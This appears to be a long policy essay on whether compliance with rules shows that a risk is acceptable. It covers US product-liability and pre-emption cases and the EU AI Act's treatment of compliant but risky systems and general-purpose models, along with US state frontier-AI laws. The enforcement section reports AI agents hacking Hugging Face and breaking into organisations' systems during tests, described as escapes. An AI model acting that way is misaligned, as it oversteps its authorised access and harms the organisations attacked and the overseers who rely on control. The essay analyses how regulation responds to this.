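A rule-maker is usually better placed than a licensing official to judge a risk. The rule-maker can collect data from a whole industry, hear from critics and answer to elected politicians, while the official has one application to review and a deadline to meet.

But some rules never involved a judgment about the remaining risk. EPA's first standards for toxic air pollutants under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments were based on the emissions levels the cleanest plants were achieving, and the agency considered health only later. Scrutiny also varies widely among medical devices sold legally in the United States. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent an average of about 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval, the full safety review for high-risk devices, but only about 20 hours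 on a device that reached the market as "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The existing device might never have had a safety review, so the maker of the new one could comply fully without anyone having weighed the risk of either.

A defender can reply that the official should send a doubtful rule back to the rule-maker, who can fix it for everybody. That is sensible, but the official still has to decide on the application in the meantime, and it would be a mistake to presume that the product is safe based on a judgment nobody made.

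### Whether the weighing covers this case

The philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a good rule fits its purpose imperfectly. A rule is a generalisation that people follow even where it doesn't hold. A restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers will turn away a quiet dog and admit a noisy person. Schauer still thought rules were often worth having because they stop unreliable officials from making bad decisions, even though they also stop good officials from making better ones. This is reasonable when the exceptions are minor. If the exception is a reactor below a weak dam, following the rule could lead to the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

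Some of these failures come from a rule's simplicity rather than from fixing its content in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates the two. A flood rule could require different walls for plants downstream of dams, and an official could apply it without reassessing the risk, but the rule-maker would have to anticipate the danger from dams when writing it.

The rule-maker's judgment also covers a product only if passing the test means the product has the level of risk the rule-maker had in mind. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese warned regulators not to assume that performance-based rules work, though he did not oppose such rules. His summary of that article in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), gives several examples of what can go wrong. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for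 seven years by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

A company can also pass an honest test and still sell a dangerous product. American regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and only later realised that air bags that passed could endanger children and smaller adults. They linked more than 290 deaths to air bags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Adults found child-resistant medicine bottles so hard to open that some left the caps off, which put the medicine within a child's reach. Regulators took years to require that the bottles also be manageable for adults.

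The argument is weakest for the management-based rules that Coglianese and Lazer described, because the rule-maker leaves the firm to weigh the risk at each plant.

### What a second weighing costs

Kaplow's article mainly compares the costs of rules, which lawmakers spell out in advance, with those of open-ended standards such as "take reasonable care", which officials interpret after people have acted. Rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to do the research first. Standards cost more to apply because the people who follow and enforce them have to repeat some of that work. People are also more likely to comply with a rule because they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

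Suppose a regulator could write a detailed rule at a cost of *F*₁ and apply it for *c*₁ per licence, or write an open-ended standard for *F*₂ and apply it for *c*₂. The rule is cheaper if the number of licences *N* satisfies

$$N > \frac{F_1 - F_2}{c_2 - c_1}$$

If the rule costs $20 million to write and $1 million per licence to apply, and the standard costs $2 million to write and $3 million per licence to apply, the rule is cheaper once there are more than nine licences. For 100 licences, the rule costs $120 million and the standard costs $302 million. So it made some sense for the AEC to judge the first few reactors case by case, and for the NRC to prefer findings that apply to every plant.

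These savings are a good reason to have rules, but they don't show that officials should never look further. Suppose a second weighing costs $2 million per licence and changes the result for only one plant in 50, the one below the old dam. The regulator spends $100 million to find it. If the dam adds a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident costing $100 billion, the expected harm over 40 years is

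$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 40 \times \$100 \text{ billion} = \$400 \text{ million}$$

A review that seldom changes anything can still be worthwhile if the accident it might prevent would be bad enough. A $100 million flood wall that removes $400 million in expected harm is worth $300 million more than it costs, so the 50 reviews pay for themselves three times over. If the worst accident would cost only $1 billion, the expected harm is $4 million, and neither the wall nor the reviews are worth the money.

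The regulator could also ask each applicant a short list of questions about unusual features of its site and design, which would be cheaper than reviewing every plant in full. If that costs $50,000 per licence and leads to one full review, the total is $4.5 million. All these figures are invented, and the saving depends on someone thinking to ask about dams. But the example shows why a presumption with exceptions can be better than full reviews for everyone or for no one.

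In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, gave a well-known warning about chasing small risks. He described a dispute over whether to spend $9.3 million cleaning the last of the soil at a waste site in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to safely eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days, but no children played there because it was a swamp. Spending money this way leaves less for larger dangers elsewhere.

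This is a strong argument against an official who asks every applicant for one more precaution. It gives less support to the claim that rule-makers have already weighed the risk properly, because Breyer thought that regulators often set bad priorities. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants compare risks across agencies, which would add more weighing by a different body. An official with some discretion could also drop a requirement that achieves nothing in a particular case.

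Equal treatment is a weaker reason for stopping at compliance than it first appears because, as Schauer pointed out, a rule can treat different cases alike. Two reactors with identical flood walls get the same treatment even if one sits below a dam and the people near it face a greater risk. Discretion can be unfair too, if officials look harder at plants whose neighbours can afford lawyers. Regulators could reduce that unfairness by asking every applicant the same questions and publishing their reasons for any extra demand.

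Predictability matters more, because a company can design a plant to meet a known rule but not an objection that nobody has raised yet. This is an argument for examining unusual features early, before the company has spent most of its money, and for requiring a specific reason to look beyond the rules.

### When compliance is a defence in court

Regulators correct their mistakes, but often slowly. The EPA took more than seven years to act on its higher estimate of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide. If people are harmed in the meantime, liability is supposed to make the company pay and so give it a reason to do more than the rules require. That works only if the company cannot defend itself by proving that it complied.

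According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, American courts have traditionally treated safety regulations as a minimum level of care. Breaking a regulation is *negligence per se*, which means the breach itself establishes that the company was careless, but complying with one is only evidence that the company took enough care.

Courts take a similar view of industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey, while other tugs heard the forecast by radio and took shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these two responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. The officials who write an industry's rules can also be too slow to require one.

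The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that courts often follow, kept the traditional position that a jury should consider compliance but may still find the product defective. Under its commentary, compliance could settle the matter if the rule is recent, addresses the specific feature in dispute and came from a thorough, expert process. If someone misled the agency or withheld information from it, compliance deserves little or no weight.

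For a time, compliance was not a complete defence even for nuclear operators. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was found to be contaminated in November 1974 and died in a car crash days later. Her father sued the company, which argued that it had largely followed the federal rules. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out $10 million in punitive damages under state law. The majority acknowledged the tension in letting a state jury punish a federally regulated company, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. Congress amended the law on nuclear liability in 1988, and several appeals courts have since held that the federal dose limits define the care an operator owes its neighbours, which makes it much harder for them to win a case against a plant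 that stays within those limits.

A company can also escape liability through *pre-emption*, where federal law displaces the state law under which someone is suing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had given the device premarket approval, and the statute barred states from imposing safety requirements that differed from federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that a damages award would be such a requirement. Patients can still sue if a maker broke the FDA's rules.

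A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), compliance did not protect Wyeth, the maker of an anti-nausea drug. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm to gangrene after an injection of the drug went wrong. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid the method of injection used. The Supreme Court upheld her award six to three, reasoning that Congress had not expressly barred such suits for prescription drugs and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval. The Court also thought lawsuits useful for uncovering hazards, since the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

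In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the reasoning in *Riegel* to pesticide labels. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years before he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Durnell could not sue over the missing warning, because federal law barred states from adding to the approved label and Monsanto could not add the warning without EPA's permission.

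It seems unfair to make a company pay damages for using a label the law required. Uniform rules also help a company that sells one product in every state. WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* quotes Monsanto's lawyer telling the Court that it "shouldn't let a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment". Experts told WPLN that a ruling for Monsanto could greatly reduce the company's liability in tens of thousands of other cases. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which fall under similar statutes.

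The majority answered the concern about new evidence by citing EPA's procedures. Manufacturers must report new information about harmful effects, EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition for a change and go to court if EPA refuses. These safeguards all depend on EPA judging the evidence well and in reasonable time. The opinion cites a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court set aside EPA's 2020 conclusions on glyphosate. A successful petition also changes only future labels and does not compensate people who are already ill.

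Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought Congress meant EPA's approval to be only preliminary evidence that a label was adequate. She cited a Roundup label that EPA approved in 1999. The agency soon found that the product could leak onto users who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto because the label did not warn them. She also argued that the prospect of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to look for dangers an agency has missed.

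Whichever side read the statute correctly, the decision weakens the case for stopping at compliance. Someone can consistently argue either that a licensing authority need not look beyond the rules because injured people can sue, or that compliance should prevent lawsuits because the authority has examined the product carefully. But someone who makes both arguments leaves only the rule-maker to deal with a risk the rule missed.

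### Harms too large to pay for

Even without these defences, damages work poorly for the largest accidents. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and the company responsible is worth $5 billion. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000 saves the public an expected

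$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$100 \text{ billion} = \$10 \text{ million a year}$$

If a precaution costs a company $2 million a year but saves it only $500,000 a year in expected damages, the company would lose money by adopting it, even though the public would gain $10 million a year.

Compulsory insurance makes more money available, but the amount is limited. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $200 billion, and the plant's owner has survived only with state support.

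Harms that appear slowly are difficult for another reason. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 would get a certain cancer anyway, and emissions from a compliant plant cause another 100 cases. Doctors usually can't tell which patients belong to which group. The chance that the plant caused any one patient's cancer is

$$\frac{100}{1{,}100} \approx 9\%$$

A court normally requires a patient to show that the plant more likely than not caused the cancer, so the company may pay for none of the 100 cases. The company may also have closed by the time the cancers appear. Bazelon worried about this kind of harm at Maine Yankee, and the possibility of a lawsuit would do little to prevent it.

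Defenders can reply that these are reasons to regulate dangerous industries in advance, as licensing already does. That is true, but it means the rules for preventing the worst accidents have to be good without much help from the courts.

### Five conditions for presuming safety

A licensing authority can reasonably presume that a compliant plant or product is safe enough when five conditions hold:

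1. *The rule-maker weighed the risk that remains.* The authority should be able to point to where somebody estimated it and explained why it was acceptable. A rule that copies common practice doesn't meet this condition.
2. *The compliance test tracks the harm.* Products that pass should be safer in ordinary use than products that fail, even after companies have learned how to pass.
3. *The case resembles those the rule was written for.* The authority needs to know what the rule-maker assumed about sites, designs and users, and check whether those assumptions hold here.
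4. *Someone is able to show special circumstances.* That person needs access to the relevant information, enough money and expertise to use it, and an official who will listen.
5. *The rule-maker revises the rule as knowledge changes.* The agency needs to receive new evidence, have the legal power to act on it and use that power within a reasonable time.

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If a plant stands below a dam that the rule-maker never considered, the licensing official can examine that plant and leave the rule alone. Only the rule-maker can correct a mistake in the science. Until that happens, officials could issue shorter licences or add conditions they can remove later. If outsiders can't afford to investigate, the authority should investigate for them or pay someone else to, as Bazelon suggested.

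The authority should also have to show that most of these conditions hold. It has the documents behind the rule, it chose the test, and it knows when it last reviewed the evidence. An objector who has to prove that nobody weighed a risk may find no document that shows this. It is fairer to ask the objector to identify what is unusual about a particular plant, provided the company first discloses enough information to do so.

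How strictly to apply the conditions depends on the worst plausible harm. A workshop with a recognised machine guard can get its permit without much inquiry, because an injured worker can probably obtain compensation and injuries will soon alert the regulator to a bad guard. An accident at a large reactor could cause more damage than its owner can pay for, and decades may pass before an accident reveals a mistake in the rules. The regulator should therefore confirm all five conditions before relying on a reactor's compliance, and check them again while the plant is running. The 737 MAX would have failed at least the second condition, because the four-second assumption did not reflect how quickly airline pilots respond.

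## European law on AI that complies and is still risky

In most of the disputes described so far, judges had to decide whether a compliant plant or product could still be too dangerous. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly settles that question in Article 82, which sets out how national authorities should deal with an AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The article covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The main requirements for these systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The most capable general-purpose models fall under separate rules, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. Under those rules, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Commission may intervene if it has serious concerns.

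### Acceptable risk in high-risk systems

The Act distinguishes a *model* from a *system*, which is the finished product a company builds on a model. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or sorting emergency calls, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The *provider* is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

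*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. The provider must then adopt measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this, but in practice it is usually the provider, which also checks its own compliance for most of the listed purposes.

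Article 9 does not define "acceptable" either. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", without mentioning cost. Read literally, that is stricter than the British workplace duty, which takes cost into account. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes reading the phrase together with proportionality and the British ALARP principle. That would make the duty more workable but also bring in the uncertainty about what counts as disproportionate.

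Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, emergency dispatchers might rely on a program for so long that they lose the skill to judge calls themselves. If the provider can do nothing about that, the risk falls outside the article, however serious it is.

### The presumption of conformity

Providers will be able to follow European technical standards instead of interpreting Article 9 for themselves. Under Article 40, a system that meets a *harmonised standard* benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption concerns legality, not safety. Article 79 implies that a provider can follow a standard and still break the Act, since an authority that takes emergency measures against a non-compliant system must report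 whether a shortcoming in the standard was the cause (ai-act-law.eu).

According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, providers following the risk management standard EN 18228 should begin with safe design, then add protective measures, and rely on instructions and training only for the risks that remain. They may sell the system only if the overall residual risk is acceptable, and they must describe that risk in the instructions for use.

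In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. That October they shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it is unclear whether any AI standard had reached that stage by early December 2026.

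### A compliant system that misses emergencies

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. In testing, it wrongly gives a low rank to 1 in 1,000 urgent calls. The company judges this acceptable because human dispatchers do no better. An ambulance service with 10,000 urgent calls a year can expect about ten such errors.

A phone manufacturer then releases a noise filter that removes the sound of laboured breathing, which the software had used as a sign of urgency. The error rate rises to 1 in 100, or about 100 calls a year. The software company could not reasonably have predicted this.

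Under Article 79, if the national authority has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must check the system against every requirement in the Act. The definition of such a risk comes from a 2019 EU regulation on product checks and covers potential harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended purpose. If the authority finds a breach, perhaps because the company ignored complaints from ambulance crews, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.

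If there is no breach, the authority turns to Article 82. After consulting the public body that protects fundamental rights, it must set a deadline for the company to take all appropriate measures so that the software "no longer presents that risk". The company must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states immediately, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

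The company cannot defend itself by saying it followed the standard. But it does not have to make the software perfect, because only unreasonable risk counts. Bringing the error rate back to 1 in 1,000 would probably be enough. Unlike the American backfit rule, Article 82 has no cost test, although the company could argue about cost when the Commission reviews the measure.

A system can satisfy Article 9 and still present an unacceptable risk if Article 9 tests the provider's judgment, given what it could have known, and Article 82 tests the result. This reading makes more sense than one in which Article 9 requires the risk actually to be acceptable, because then any system that failed under Article 82 would also have broken Article 9, and Article 82 would be nearly useless. On the better reading, Article 82 covers hazards that nobody foresaw, such as the noise filter, and risks that the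 provider cannot design away. It is similar to the FAA's separate finding that nothing makes an aircraft unsafe, except that the European authority can act whenever the evidence appears.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, partly because the standards were not ready. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

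Article 82 is in a different chapter from those requirements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the article's original starting date as 2 August 2026 in *Article 82*, part of its edition of the Act. The article may therefore already be formally in force. This makes little practical difference because an authority can't sensibly find that a system complies with requirements that don't apply yet. Until they do, authorities have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices or general product safety. Systems already on sale when the requirements take effect will also generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so some of the oldest software may remain outside Article 82 for years.

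### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The second set of rules covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The provider must notify the Commission about such a model but doesn't need a licence to release it.

Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to evaluate the model, "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Unlike Article 9, it does not explicitly require the remaining risk to be acceptable. A provider that only slightly reduced an enormous risk could claim to have mitigated it.

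The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

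Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, and none appears to exist yet for these models. The Code is therefore good evidence that a signatory meets Article 55, but the Commission isn't bound to accept it. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to show its compliance by other adequate means.

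### Whether following the Code protects a provider

The Act does not apply Article 82 to models. The Commission's powers over them come from Articles 92 and 93, and seem to apply even to a provider that follows the Code.

Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies, if the documents the office has received are insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. It does not need to suspect that the provider broke a rule to investigate these risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

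Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests have legal force, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with one as a ground for a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

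Article 93 is drafted a little oddly. It lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but it omits Article 55. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking Article 55, but if it wants the provider to add safeguards, it apparently has to show a danger, whether or not the provider broke a rule.

A provider that follows the Code would still have decent arguments. Under Article 93 the Commission *may* act where "necessary and appropriate", whereas under Article 82 a national authority *must* act. The provider could cite its own tests to show that the concern is unsubstantiated. It could also offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case. No court appears to have ruled on how much weight the Code deserves in such a dispute.

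### How a provider accepts its own risk

Commitment 4 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses residual risk. It requires the provider to set criteria for accepting each systemic risk, apply them, and go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks meet those criteria.

Providers must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines "tiers" based mainly on what the model can do. For example, a provider might put a model in a higher cyber tier once it can break into a well-defended network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The provider also states in advance what safeguards each tier would require and explains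 why its method ensures that the risk is acceptable.

The Code has no equivalent of EPA's limit of 100 in a million or the NRC's safety goals. A provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". As a result, "acceptable" has no common meaning across the industry, and two companies could reach different verdicts on similar models while both following the Code. The drafters had a good reason to allow estimates in words, since nobody can yet calculate the yearly chance that a model helps someone cause an epidemic.

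If the risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the provider must act before going further. It can add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or withdraw it, and must then reassess the risk.

### The safety margin

The provider must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

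Suppose a company's next cyber tier begins at a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 48%. In the past, outside testers with better tools have raised such scores by 8 percentage points, and the company expects software updates to add another 6. If *s* is the measured score, *e* the allowance for weak testing, *g* the allowance for later improvement and *T* the start of the tier, the model stays below the tier only if

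$$s + e + g < T$$

Here the left side is 48 + 8 + 6 = 62, so the company should adopt the stronger safeguards now, even though the model passed the test by 12 points.

Safeguards also need a margin. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in testing but only 95% once attackers have practised, five times as many get through.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not say how large it should be. A company that wanted to release the model could estimate the two allowances at 5 and 4 points instead of 8 and 6, which would bring the total to 57. The margin therefore helps most when the company has records of how far its earlier tests were wrong. The Code mentions the accuracy of past assessments as something to consider.

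### Models that are "similarly safe"

A provider can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

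If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the provider does not need to use outside evaluators, report to the AI Office every six months or publish a summary of its assessment. This exemption saves effort on small, cheap versions of existing models. It should seldom apply to a company's most powerful new model, which will usually score higher than any earlier model.

The weakness is in which models qualify as reference models. A model that went through the full assessment qualifies, but so does a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The older model may never have had a full assessment. The American route that lets medical devices onto the market as "substantially equivalent" to older ones has a similar problem. If a reference model later no longer qualifies, the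 provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time if the reason was a newly discovered danger.

### The provider as judge

The obvious objection to Commitment 4 is that the company chooses the tiers, runs many of the tests, sets the margin and announces the result, while having a great deal to gain from releasing the model. It can even move a tier later if it records and explains the change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Commercial pressure makes this reliance on providers more worrying. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch)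 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, acknowledged a clear danger that companies would release products they had not tested enough.

The reply is that the AI Office can review the provider's judgment. The provider must send it a report that justifies the decision and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Unless the model is "similarly safe", the provider must also look for independent evaluators and, if it can't find qualified ones, allow for the extra uncertainty. The AI Office can then demand further information under Article 91 or test the model itself.

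The safety report that an AI provider must give the AI Office is a real check, and much of it resembles a British safety case. But a British offshore operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, whereas an AI provider only has to deliver its report by the day of release. Parts of the report can arrive up to 15 working days later if the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. The public may therefore be using the model before any official has read the argument that it is safe. If the provider has published the model for download, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

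The reply also depends on having enough reviewers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 providers, so 36 staff would be about two to seven per provider. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the computing threshold. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office does have outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts.

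### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after two incidents made them look urgent. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public.

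The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

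In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting, the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

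Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, it did not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the Act or asked one to withdraw or restrict a model.

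The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, that excludes models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" before they reach the market. An unreleased model that escapes from a test might fit that description. The argument is weaker for a model the company already sells, and Article 55 expressly covers risks that arise from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exclusion does apply, the Act would do little to regulate the period when a model is newest and its developer understands it least.

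OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but their cases may not show whether following it is enough. The Commission could find that their tests or security fell short of Article 55, which would make these ordinary cases of non-compliance. They would test whether the Code is enough only if the Commission accepted that a company had done everything in it and still wanted the company to do more.

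## American AI laws and developers' own safety frameworks

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a dangerous model even if the developer seems to have followed every rule. American law has no close equivalent. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an annual audit. None of these laws appears to set a maximum level of risk for a model. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so the company that builds a model decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

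### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, lists what a safety framework must cover. The company has to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the adequacy of those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

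The Act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability for harm on that scale. A compliant developer has therefore published a plan and followed it, but the developer chose how much risk the plan accepts.

Penalising companies for breaking their own safety frameworks can discourage precise commitments. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a set of hacking tasks until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. A second company promises only to "take test results into account". Each then releases a model that scores 65%, without outside testing. The first has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The second has probably complied, although its model is just as dangerous. A cautious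 lawyer might advise the first company to make its next framework vaguer.

Publishing the plans gives some protection against this, because critics can see when a plan commits a company to very little. But a company can change its plan, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

### New York: the bar on unreasonable risk

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, went further by barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have worked rather like the FAA's finding that nothing about an aircraft makes it unsafe, because officials could have objected to a release even if the developer had followed its own plan.

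The bar on unreasonably risky models does not appear to have survived. The amending act, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original article in full and replaced it. Morrison Foerster lists no such bar in its detailed description of the new duties. A large developer still may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts. Legislators kept a passage about developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but only in the act's statement of purpose.

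When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, compliance will therefore show much the same thing as it does in California. New York will at least get more information than California, and get it sooner. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Every three months, large developers must also send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office can demand further reports.

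The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Injured people cannot sue under the Act.

### Illinois: an audit of the plan

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will operate their models in all of them.

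Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law differs from those of the other two states by requiring an audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explains any deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later Californian bill, adds that state officials can see the full report and that the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law.

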